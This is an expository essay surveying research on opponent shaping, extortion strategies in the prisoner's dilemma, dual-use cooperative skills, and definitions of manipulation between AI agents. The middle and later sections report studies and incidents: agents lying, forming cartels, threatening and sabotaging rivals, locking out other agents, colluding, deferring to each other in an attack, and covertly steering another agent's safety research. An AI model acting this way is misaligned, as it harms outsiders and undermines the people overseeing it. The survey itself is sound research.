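Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced shaping to a small change in ordinary training. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. Standard training makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage for the agent, $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

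$$A^{*}_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the advantage for the other agent, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. The sum in brackets measures how well things have gone for the agent so far.

Suppose an action would leave the agent 0.5 worse off and the other agent 1 better off, and that $\beta\gamma$ is 0.5. If the past sum is +2, the action scores −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = +0.5, and training makes it more likely. If the past sum is −2, it scores −1.5, and training makes it less likely. The agent thus learns to return good treatment and withhold favours after bad treatment.

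Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the LOLA update has a similar form. Their agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with each other and with an agent that always cooperated, and an agent that always defected could not exploit them. An agent using the method must know how well the other agent is doing, which a stranger might not reveal. In a negotiation experiment, Duque and colleagues made both sides' values public so that their agents would not have an unfair advantage over ordinary learners.

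The method takes little compute, so it extends to larger problems. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a simulation in which companies choose how much to spend on reducing climate risk and investors choose which companies to fund. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners. But the simulation's default settings hardly presented a social dilemma, and the researchers had to make climate risk 70 times more responsive to spending to create one.

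### Extortion

The policy that M-FOS used against naive learners resembles a strategy that Press and Dyson found ten years earlier, in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012). They proved that one player can force an unfair division of the gains from cooperation, whatever the other player does. Their example uses the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the extorting player bases each move only on the previous round.

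| Previous round | Chance that the extorting player cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorting player cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the target cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If $s_E$ and $s_T$ are the average scores of the extorting player and the target over a long game, these probabilities enforce

$$s_E - 1 = 3\,(s_T - 1).$$

The extorting player's gain above the 1 point of mutual defection is three times the target's, so this strategy has an extortion factor of 3. Researchers call these zero-determinant strategies because, when the scores are written in terms of determinants, the strategies' probabilities make one determinant zero.

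If the target always cooperates, the extorting player stops cooperating with probability 2/13 after a round in which it cooperated, and resumes with probability 7/26 after a round in which it defected. In the long run, it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The target gets 3 points in each of those rounds and nothing in the other 4, an average of 21/11, or 1.91. The extorting player gets 3 points in each of the 7 rounds and 5 in each of the other 4, an average of 41/11, or 3.73.

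| Target's behaviour | Target's average | Extorting player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |

The target can't improve on 1.91 by defecting now and then. If the target always cooperates otherwise, one more round of cooperation from the extorting player is worth about 7.1 points to it, with 3 points coming at once and the rest because cooperation tends to continue. If the target defects while the extorting player cooperates, it gains 2 points immediately but lowers the chance of cooperation in the next round from 11/13 to 1/2, which loses it 2.45 points on average. If it defects while the extorting player defects, it gains 1 point and loses 1.91. Defecting lowers the target's total in both cases, so its best reply is to always cooperate, even though the other player keeps most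 of the gain. Retaliation doesn't help either, because a tit-for-tat player keeps the two scores equal, and the only equal scores that satisfy the equation are 1 and 1.

As the extortion factor grows, the extorting player's best score rises towards a limit of 4⅓, but the target's score falls towards 1, where the target no longer has a reason to cooperate. A factor of 1 gives a fair division, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies with this factor. Extortion and fair reciprocity therefore belong to the same mathematical family and differ in how they divide the gains.

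Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of target. The first simply adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score, as a naive learner does. In their simulations against a strategy with an extortion factor of 5, every target of this kind ended up conceding the full extortionate share. The second kind realises that the extorting player might change its strategy. It can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope of better terms.

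An agent can discover extortion without being shown how. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against a player that always found a near-perfect reply to M-FOS's next policy. M-FOS scored −0.71 on average, which is better than it would get from mutual cooperation, and the two players' scores had almost the linear relation that Press and Dyson describe.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues argue that extortion gets selfish agents out of mutual defection. They analysed a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same structure as Foerster and colleagues' game, but with 2 points added to every payoff, so that mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point and mutual defection gives 0. Some agents were naive learners, while others were learning-aware, meaning that their training accounted for how the other player's policy would change over many episodes.

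Even when they started out defecting in every round, the learning-aware agents came to extort naive learners. A pure defector can discover extortion because it sees how its behaviour affects a learner. If it begins to reward cooperation, the learner cooperates more, and the defector's score rises.

Meulemans and colleagues then trained two of these extorting agents against each other, and both became cooperative. Press and Dyson's example helps to explain why. If both players use the strategy with factor 3, each player's gain above 1 must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so they end up defecting against each other and getting 1 point each. But each player is also a target of the other's extortion, and a target raises its score by cooperating more, so both learn to concede. If they concede at a similar pace, neither is exploited for long, and they can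 end up cooperating on fair terms. This depends on the two being similarly good at shaping each other. When Lu and colleagues matched their far-sighted shaper against LOLA, a weaker shaper, LOLA did most of the conceding.

In a mixed group, encounters with naive learners push an agent from defection towards extortion, while encounters with other learning-aware agents push it from extortion towards cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents in mixed groups learned to cooperate with one another, even if they had started as unconditional defectors. Learning-aware agents grouped only with each other stayed in mutual defection. Without naive learners, they could not observe anyone learning within the span of their own training, so they could not discover that reciprocity changes what others do.

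This account also explains earlier results. M-FOS agents practised on naive learners before meeting each other, so they learned to extort first. A LOLA agent models its opponent as a naive learner that starts from the opponent's actual policy. With only a few steps of lookahead, the simulated learner stays close to the real opponent, so both pressures act on LOLA. Meulemans and colleagues tested this by extending LOLA's lookahead to 20 steps. Two such agents no longer cooperated, because each was trying to extort the other, and a new naive learner trained against one of them gave in to extortion. When they added a term to LOLA that restored the pressure from the real opponent, its performance improved. Changing the factor their theory identifies weakened cooperation and then recovered it, which is good evidence for the mechanism, at least in the prisoner's dilemma.

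Meulemans and colleagues next moved from exact calculations to neural networks that learn from experience. A naive learner usually updates on a batch of games played in parallel, so another agent's action in one game slightly changes how the learner will play all of them. Their training method, COALA-PG, credits each action with these effects across the whole batch. Agents trained with this method in a mixed group cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners, without being told which kind of player they faced. When the same networks were trained with the M-FOS update rule, which gives too little weight to effects on later episodes, the whole group ended up defecting. So the right mixture of partners isn't enough if the training signal underweights an action's effect on the other agent's learning.

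The same pattern appeared in a small two-player version of Cleanup, in which an agent can freeze the other for five steps. Learning-aware agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and to attack less. The naive learners still earned more than they did against agents trained with rival methods, because the river was cleaner and more apples grew. When learning-aware agents from a mixed training group played each other, they shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with the rival methods did.

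### Removing the naive learners

Meulemans and colleagues had to supply naive learners for other agents to practise extortion on, which developers might have no reason to do in a real deployment. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that ordinary agents can fill this role. Modern sequence models, the type of network behind language models, are capable of in-context learning, which means they can adapt to what they have seen so far without any change to their parameters. An agent that adapts to its partner during an episode behaves like a fast naive learner, while training changes its parameters slowly over many episodes. The same agent can therefore be shaped by its partner within an episode and learn to shape its partner over many episodes.

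In their experiment, agents played the prisoner's dilemma in episodes of 100 rounds. Each learning agent played half of its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents had to work out whom they were playing from the moves alone.

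Weis and colleagues trained small networks with two methods. A2C is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that treats other agents as part of the environment. In Predictive Policy Improvement, a new method, the network learns to predict the course of the game, simulates 15 rounds ahead, and favours actions that lead to more reward. Neither method contains a term for shaping other agents. With both, the learning agents converged to cooperation with each other across 10 random seeds.

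Weis and colleagues then tested the proposed mechanism step by step:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent within an episode and to switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by making cooperation the frozen agent's best reply while taking the larger share.
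3. They took two agents with such extortion policies and trained them against each other. Each drew more cooperation out of the other within the episode, and training then reinforced the change.

The predictive method gave clean results at every step. With A2C, the extorting agent earned about 1.25 points per round, more than the 1 point for mutual cooperation, but its irregular play suggested a complicated strategy fitted to that opponent. In the last step, pairs of A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into defection, depending on the random seed. Mutual extortion therefore leads to cooperation less reliably than the results from the full mixture suggest.

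Weis and colleagues also removed one part of the full experiment at a time. When learning agents trained only against each other, without the random strategies, they ended in mutual defection. This test also changed the games that the predictive method's network had seen before training, but A2C, which has no such preparation, ended in mutual defection too. In the other test, the agents kept the mixture of opponents but received, at the start of each episode, either the exact probabilities of the fixed strategy they faced or a signal that their opponent was another learning agent. They again ended in mutual defection.

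### Cooperation between agents that can exploit each other

Surprisingly, the second of these collapses comes from giving agents more information about their partners. On Weis and colleagues' account, an agent that knows its opponent from the start doesn't need to read the opponent's moves and adapt to them, so those moves have little influence on what it does next. The other agent then gains nothing by rewarding its cooperation, and both defect.

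The cooperation in these experiments thus depends on each agent being exploitable. If a developer made an agent ignore what its partner does, nobody could extort it, but its partner would also have no selfish reason to treat it well. An agent could still resist extortion in other ways, such as refusing unfair terms while accepting fair ones, as Press and Dyson's more perceptive target does.

Weis and colleagues suggest that their result could carry over to large language models, which learn in context and train on very diverse data. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from small networks playing a game with two players and two moves. Real agents also differ in memory, computing power and access to information about each other, and the argument doesn't show that they would cooperate on fair terms when one is much better at shaping the other's learning.

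The agents also do not cooperate with everyone. Early in the mixed training, Weis and colleagues' agents defected most of the time against a fixed opponent once they had recognised it as one that did not play something like tit-for-tat. The learning-aware agents in Meulemans and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma kept extorting naive learners after they had learned to cooperate with other learning-aware agents.

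## The view that skill at influence is also skill at exploitation

Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperated with some partners and extorted others, and Sarkar and colleagues trained crewmates and impostors on the same measure of influence with opposite signs. Some researchers see a general pattern in results like these. They argue that an agent needs much the same skills to exploit others as to cooperate with them, so training that makes it better at cooperating will tend to make it better at exploiting, and vice versa. They call such skills dual-use, a term for technology with both civilian and military applications.

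### Promises and threats

Dafoe and colleagues made this argument in a paper written mainly to promote research on cooperation. They argue that cooperation depends on understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions, and that all four can also serve coercion, by which they mean getting something from another party through threats or force. An agent that understands its partner's goals can look for a deal that suits both, but it may also learn where the partner is weak. When interests differ, an agent can communicate only if it can convince others that its messages are honest and spot their false ones, and a successful liar needs the same two abilities.

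The overlap between skill at influence and skill at exploitation is clearest when an agent can make commitments. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and agent A can bind itself in advance to a rule for answering B's move. A could commit to cooperate if B cooperates and to defect if B defects. B then gets 3 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates, and both agents get 3.

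But A could also commit to answer cooperation with cooperation only some of the time, with probability *p*. B then averages 3*p* for cooperating, which is more than the 1 it gets for defecting as long as *p* is above one third. With *p* at 0.4, B's best reply is to cooperate for 1.2 points, while A gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. As *p* falls towards one third, A's payoff approaches 4⅓, the same limit as for Press and Dyson's extortion in the repeated game. The ability to commit solves the dilemma, but it also lets A take nearly all of the gain, and a purely selfish A has no reason to choose the fair rule.

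Dafoe and colleagues add that cooperation often depends on coercion. Punishment deters free-riders, and a legal contract works because each party accepts a penalty for breaking it. They also suspect that competition between groups is a good way to teach cooperation. If so, the same training would teach agents both to work together and to fight.

### Harm to outsiders

Agents that treat each other well can still harm everybody else. Dafoe and colleagues mention online black markets, where reputation systems help criminals trust one another, and bidders who collude in an auction. Societies forbid some kinds of cooperation for this reason, such as students sharing answers in an exam or firms agreeing on prices. Such harm doesn't show up in an agent's own reward, because everyone inside the arrangement gains.

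Dafoe and colleagues still consider the research worth doing. They hypothesize that large gains in cooperative skill, if many parties share them, will usually do more good than harm. Cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, whereas harm to outsiders is a possible side effect. They also expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out when both sides make them, as two chess players who train equally hard stay evenly matched, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They also point to biology and history, where larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller predatory ones.

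Lu and colleagues' results support the cancelling argument but also show its limit. Two of their far-sighted shapers cooperated almost fully with each other, but a shaper paired with a naive learner could exploit it. The argument therefore depends heavily on many parties sharing the gains, which would not happen in a market where some customers can afford much stronger agents than others. The historical argument is weaker still, because the success of large states doesn't show that the people they conquered or shut out gained anything.

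### Failures that skill does not cure

One might hope that more capable agents will simply make fewer mistakes with each other. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, explain why this holds for only some failures. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Miscoordination:** agents share a goal but fail to reach it together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could be better for some of them without being worse for any. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an example.
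- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 on different rules for making way for an emergency vehicle. One was trained on American rules, which say to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which say to pull over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Better communication and reasoning should make such failures rarer. But in conflict and collusion, greater ability can make things worse, because the agents' own goals are at odds with the outcome people want.

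The remedies can also work against each other. Training agents to find mutually profitable arrangements should reduce conflict, but it could also help them collude. Pricing software at competing petrol stations in Germany appears to have found such an arrangement by keeping prices high.

Three of the risk factors that Hammond and colleagues describe bear directly on influence, and the first is private information. The seller of a sound used car would like to tell the buyer that it is sound, but the seller of a bad car would say the same thing, so the buyer can't rely on what a seller says. An agent with private information therefore has a reason to keep it secret or misrepresent it. Because this problem comes from incentives, general progress in AI may not remove it, and differences in model size may make it easier for one agent to deceive another.

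Training selects for some behaviour, and developers and users later keep some agents and discard others. If agents survive by outperforming each other, this selection may favour aggression, deceit or spite. Agents that train against each other also keep finding each other's weaknesses and fixing their own, which can teach them skills that nobody planned.

Hammond and colleagues themselves call commitment dual-use. A criminal who locks companies' files will collect more ransoms if victims trust the promise to unlock them, so even an honest promise can serve extortion. A commitment can also protect its maker, since threatening an agent that has bound itself never to give in achieves little. But if both sides rush to commit first, they can end up with incompatible commitments that neither can withdraw. Hammond and colleagues want research to advance the beneficial uses faster than the harmful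 ones, though they concede that nobody can fully separate the two.

### What training regimes may teach

In the August 2026 essay *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson connects these pressures to how AI companies train groups of agents now or may train them soon. Anderson is a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI.

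In fully cooperative training, agents work towards a common result. The only form AI companies have made public is subagent training, in which an agent learns to carry out tasks for a coordinating agent. Anderson worries that an agent trained this way will learn to defer to other agents in general, and drop its own task for one a group has taken up.

Some evidence supports this. OpenAI believes that subagent training was a large part of why its agents deferred to one another before a group of them attacked another company in 2026. That explanation for the observed deference is still a hypothesis. OpenAI let agents delegate work and communicate in only a fraction of its training samples. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that agents may also seek help from others because it makes success more likely. Anderson would find a habit left over from subagent training less worrying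 than a general strategy that agents had discovered because it works.

A developer might instead reward each agent for its share of a group's success. An agent could then earn more reward by contributing more or by appearing to. Anderson predicts free-riding, false claims of credit and attempts to disguise useful work so that other agents cannot take it over. Anderson infers this from the agents' incentives and gives no observed case. Hammond and colleagues list as an open question whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict.

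The prisoner's dilemma suggests that rewarding relative performance could have a strong effect. Suppose each agent's reward is its own score minus the other's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both worth 0, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets −5. Repeating the game no longer encourages cooperation, because one agent can gain only what the other loses. Also rewarding the group's total would leave some reason to cooperate, so the danger depends on how heavily the developer weights relative performance.

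Competitive training rewards an agent for doing better than its rivals, for example at making money. Anderson expects it to encourage exploitation and attempts to gain power over other agents, and the evidence for this is more direct. In a simulated business contest, Anthropic's Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals after being trained on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. This behaviour disappeared in a later model that Anthropic built without that training. The comparison doesn't show which kind of training was responsible. If it was the training on resisting hostile agents, the models learned to attack from training meant to teach defence, much as the dual-use view would predict.

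Anderson's remaining steps are forecasts. One is that more competitive training will produce more extreme behaviour. Another is that agents hardened against exploitation will hold their goals more firmly and so become harder for people to correct. Anderson also doubts that a second model could solve the problem by grading the agents' conduct, because training will favour subtler misconduct as long as misconduct earns reward.

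### Choosing which skills to advance

The usual answer is to advance the skills and dispositions that help cooperation more than they help coercion. Clifton and Martin called this "differential progress" when they proposed it for the Cooperative AI Foundation's own work, in a seminar in the Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022) series.

Dafoe and colleagues had already suggested some candidates. One is cheap talk, since listeners can ignore it, as Jaques and colleagues argue. But Dafoe and colleagues themselves point out that liars also benefit from communicating well.

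Contracts are a better candidate. Since both parties must agree to a contract, neither should expect to lose by it. By contrast, an agent that threatens to use the fining beam unless its neighbour hands over a patch of apples can leave the neighbour worse off than if they had never met. But an agent may also sign a contract because it has been threatened. Dafoe and colleagues' other suggestions include reputation systems, trusted mediators and hardware that verifies what an agent has observed. These look promising, but they are parts of an agent's environment, not skills it could learn through training.

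The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes studying agents one property at a time. Researchers would measure how strongly an agent has a property, such as credibility or spite, and separately work out how that property affects other agents. The essay lists persuasiveness, coerciveness and deception alongside credibility and trustworthiness. It doesn't label any property good or bad, because that depends on the agent's other properties and where it is deployed. It also distinguishes capabilities (what an agent can do) from propensities (what it tends to do).

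Press and Dyson's fair strategies differ from their extortionate ones in the extortion factor. Even if developers cannot teach an agent how to reciprocate without also teaching it how to extort, they might still influence which factor it chooses.

There is some evidence that models' propensities vary independently of their capability. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which language models of similar ability played a repeated social dilemma over many generations, and each generation could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout, while groups of Gemini agents often fell below 60 per cent.

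Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports more mixed results. In one experiment, three copies of a model had four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and did not know about each other at first. Every model tested began to sabotage its rivals. With Mythos 5, one of the strongest, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. But the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. The same models were good at both winning a fight and ending one, and a truce depends on the winner being willing to give up its advantage.

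Propensities can be dual-use as well. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives the example of punitiveness, which can sustain cooperation or worsen a conflict. Few people would want to deploy an agent with no punitiveness, because anyone could exploit it.

Trust raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic tested whether models could discount a source that lied, and whether groups would listen to a member whose private facts contradicted the apparent consensus. Making a model more sceptical of everyone would help with the first task and hurt with the second. Mythos 5 did best at both, so better judgement can reduce both errors. But Dafoe and colleagues' argument implies that an agent that can tell what deserves belief also knows better how to make a lie believable.

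The Cooperative AI Foundation largely accepts the objection. Its course unit *7 Back-fire Risks* describes essentially every capability that gives influence over others, including opponent shaping, as dual-use, and says it is not yet clear what differential progress would look like in this field. The Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* invites research on how far such progress is possible.

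*Cooperative AI*, an essay about what confuses newcomers to the field, replies that other developers are building these capabilities anyway, so cooperation researchers should study them and try to steer their use. This is convincing for persuasion, which general-purpose models will acquire in any case, but less so for opponent shaping, because many of its methods came from researchers whose aim was cooperation.

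A good propensity must also survive later training. Extorting naive learners increases an agent's own reward, so further training on that reward with such partners will push the agent towards extortion. The Foundation's research questions include how robust propensities are to this kind of pressure.

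## What separates coordination from manipulation

A developer who wants agents to coordinate without manipulating each other needs a test that tells the two apart. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers offer several, and the tests often disagree about the same behaviour. Six cases bring out the differences:

1. An agent in Cleanup moves only when it is going after an apple, so its movements reveal to a neighbour that food has appeared.
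2. A player uses tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.
3. A player uses Press and Dyson's extortionate strategy with factor 3 in the same game.
4. A buyer's agent tells a seller's agent that a rival has quoted a lower price, but no such quote exists.
5. Two sellers' agents agree on a floor below which neither will sell.
6. An AI researcher steers a colleague towards a new line of work, hiding its goal of drawing the colleague away from productive research.

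### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found that existing definitions of manipulation rest on four concepts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They were concerned with AI systems that manipulate people without the designers intending it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, quote a definition from the same group that also covers AI targets. Under that definition, a system manipulates "a human (or other agent)" if it behaves as though it had something to gain from changing them, and does so deliberately and without their knowledge, whether or not it harms them.

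An agent has an incentive to influence another if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, with nodes for the agent's decisions, the features of the world those decisions may affect, and the agent's reward. The agent has an incentive to control a feature if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that feature to its reward. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent's move affects its partner's next move, which affects the agent's reward. The agent therefore has an incentive to control its partner's next move whether it ends up reciprocating or extorting.

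An agent with an incentive to manipulate may never discover the profitable behaviour because it had too little training, and a language model may manipulate without an incentive, simply because it imitates manipulative text. It can be unclear which nodes and arrows belong in the diagram. The incentive test is also too broad for self-interested agents, since nearly every agent in a social dilemma gains by changing what others do. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to cause a significant part of the manipulation that AI systems learn, so the diagrams may be more useful for preventing manipulation than for recognising it.

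Intent separates systematic behaviour from accidents. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends an effect if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. They make no claim about whether the system is conscious. Ashton, one of Carroll's co-authors, gives a definition with four conditions: the system could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

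Researchers can look for intent by changing what an agent's actions achieve and seeing whether its behaviour adapts. Suppose they retrained the Cleanup agent among neighbours that could not see it, and it began to wander between apples like the others. That would suggest it had stood still because of the effect this had on its neighbours.

Foresight is harder to establish because it depends on the agent's internal model of the world, which researchers cannot reliably read from a neural network. They also disagree about how much planning is enough. But a definition without intent is too broad, since an agent that made a covert, harmful move while exploring at random would count as a manipulator. Agents that behave identically can also differ in intent. A tit-for-tat player that follows two lines of hand-written code intends nothing, while a LOLA agent that learned tit-for-tat because of its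 effect on the other player arguably intends that effect.

Covertness is the degree to which the target is unaware of how the influencer is trying to change it. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness. They call influence persuasion if the target knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if the target knows but does not agree. Researchers can ask human targets whether they noticed the influence, but people often misunderstand how AI systems work, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear whether the target must be unaware of the system's existence, its training, or the way it makes decisions.

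Judging whether influence harmed someone requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. If the comparison is instead with the person's original state, every change of mind counts as harm, even learning something from the news. Some researchers therefore estimate how people would have changed without the AI system, but this still requires choosing what replaces the system in the comparison and deciding which changes are bad. Other researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but then a program that chooses maths exercises to help students learn would count as manipulative.

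### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

Covertness is also central in the philosophy of manipulation. According to *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), an especially influential view from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of.

Guilt trips are a well-known counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. A father who sighs over the phone that nobody ever visits him is open about what he wants and how he means to get it, but many people would call this manipulative. Nagging and peer pressure are just as open. Carroll and colleagues' scheme would classify an unwelcome guilt trip as coercion, but they also say coercion leaves the target only one acceptable option, and the father's children can still stay at home. Werner (2024) reports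 in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that philosophers remain divided over such cases. Susser and colleagues classify open influence as either persuasion or coercion, while several others think it can be manipulation.

A related idea is that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. On a strict reading, this covers little more than hypnosis and subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, while on a loose reading it covers any non-rational influence, including dressing well for a job interview. The idea helps little with the six cases, because in each one the influence works through the target's ability to learn or draw conclusions. For example, a target of extortion may give in because it has correctly worked out its best reply.

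Other philosophers see manipulation as trickery that puts the target into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or misplaced guilt. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that whether the state of mind is faulty depends on the influencer's own standards, much as a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false.

Werner tests Noggle's account with an imaginary man called Egon, who values only the satisfaction of his own desires. Egon sincerely believes that other people's beliefs and feelings are ideal when they serve his interests. He lies and threatens whenever it helps him, but he never leads anyone away from what he considers ideal for them, so by Noggle's standard he never manipulates. A self-interested agent resembles Egon because it is trained only to increase its own reward. If it has any standards for others, they may well be like his, so Noggle's account could fail to count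 the agents that cause concern as manipulative.

A later account by Michael Klenk fits AI better. It describes manipulators as negligent, because they use whatever works without regard to whether it gives the target a good reason to do what they want. They don't need a plan to mislead. The original influence reward encourages something close to this, because its formula measures only how much the target's behaviour changes. But Klenk's account might count an agent trained with this reward as a manipulator even when its movements lead a neighbour to food, which seems too harsh.

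A third group of accounts treats manipulation as pressure. In their 1986 work on medical consent, Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The patient is not convinced and could refuse, but would find it awkward. On this view, manipulation lies between rational persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies a great deal. This explains why guilt trips are manipulative, but it does not cover manipulation by lying, which need not involve any pressure.

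Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, which covers more examples but doesn't explain what they have in common. In later work, Noggle suggests that both lead the target into a mistake, since a person who gives in to pressure often acts against their better judgement. This account doesn't fit an extorted player, which makes no mistake in conceding. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen argue that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation.

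### Sorting influence by process

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, study influence between language-model agents and classify it by how it enters the target's decision:

- **Persuasion** provides information, arguments or framings, and the target comes to prefer the requested action.
- **Deception** introduces false information, so the target acts on premises that are wrong.
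- **Coercion** changes the target's incentives by threatening and imposing costs.

An AI agent may not be able to suffer, but a coercer can threaten the tools, task completion and performance scores it depends on. Smith and colleagues point out that a threat is only a persuasive statement about consequences unless the coercer has the power to carry it out.

Research on human targets often classifies influence by how aware people are of it and how much control they keep over their decisions. Smith and colleagues do not apply these criteria to AI agents. Doing so would require assumptions about subjective experience and cognition in AI, which researchers do not yet understand well. A transcript does, however, contain evidence of how one agent tries to influence another. In their experiments, for example, a statement counts as false if it contradicts the documents that describe the scenario.

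This rule misses some misleading statements. In a code review task, influencers made confident claims about how a company ran its software, which they had no way of knowing. The documents neither confirmed nor contradicted these claims, so the rule did not count them as false.

Awareness may still be usable as a behavioural test, which requires no view about whether the agent has experiences. The philosopher Alan Strudler holds that influence is manipulative if it works only because the target is unaware of how it works. This is hard to check with people, because nobody can have the same conversation with them twice. With an AI agent, researchers could run two copies of the target, tell only one of them the influencer's goal and methods, and compare what they do. Disclosure would stop the invented quote from working, while tit-for-tat works better the sooner the other player understands it.

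A greater weakness of sorting by process is that it doesn't separate acceptable from harmful persuasion. The case of the two researchers comes from Smith and colleagues' own experiments, in which one automated researcher often redirected another's safety research. They classify this as persuasion, and an influencer could do it without saying anything false. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane manipulates you by telling you about recent crashes that really happened.

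Smith and colleagues call deception and coercion unambiguously harmful, and consider persuasion harder to guard against because it has many legitimate uses. Tit-for-tat is a problem for their claim about coercion. An agent that deliberately plays it threatens a penalty for defection and imposes it when necessary, which fits the definition of coercion. But the threat sustains cooperation, which leaves both players better off than mutual defection.

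### Is the target better off?

If the process doesn't show whether influence is manipulative, the results might. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish process harm, which comes from subverting a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on what the person then believes or does. They note that the European Union's AI Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome. In their experiments with 10,101 people, how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed, which suggests that researchers need to measure both kinds of harm.

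Using outcomes to test for manipulation has another advantage when the target is an AI agent, because the person the agent bargains for can lose money even if the agent itself has no autonomy to violate.

A simple economic test is whether the target does better with the influence than without it. The result depends on what counts as "without". In the table, the target always gives its best reply, which earns it 3 points per round against tit-for-tat and 1.91 against extortion.

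| What the partner would do instead | What the target could then earn | Effect of tit-for-tat on the target | Effect of extortion on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | Gains 2 | Gains 0.91 |
| Cooperate on equal terms | 3 | No change | Loses 1.09 |
| Always cooperate | 5 | Loses 2 | Loses 3.09 |

Whether a strategy harms its target depends on what it is compared with. Extortion leaves the target better off than mutual defection would, but reduces its payoff by more than a third compared with fair cooperation. Even tit-for-tat harms the target compared with a partner that always cooperates, because the target could have exploited that partner.

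One might hope to avoid choosing a baseline by removing the influence and nothing else. The partner would cooperate as often as before, but regardless of what the target does. A tit-for-tat player facing a cooperative target cooperates in every round, so without the influence it would always cooperate, and the target could defect and earn 5. The extorting player cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. If it did so regardless, a target that always defected would average

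$$\frac{7 \times 5 + 4 \times 1}{11} = 3.55.$$

By this measure, tit-for-tat lowers the target's payoff by 2 points per round and extortion lowers it by only 1.64, so the fair strategy counts as more harmful. This result is absurd because the baseline includes what the target could gain by exploiting an unresponsive partner, as if the target were entitled to it.

Most people would want to conclude that extortion harms the target and tit-for-tat does not. That conclusion requires fair cooperation as the baseline, so someone must decide what is fair. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, describe extortioners as taking an "excessive share" of the surplus, which assumes that there is a proper share. An equal split is the obvious candidate in a symmetric game, but it is less clear how much the cleaners should get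 in Cleanup.

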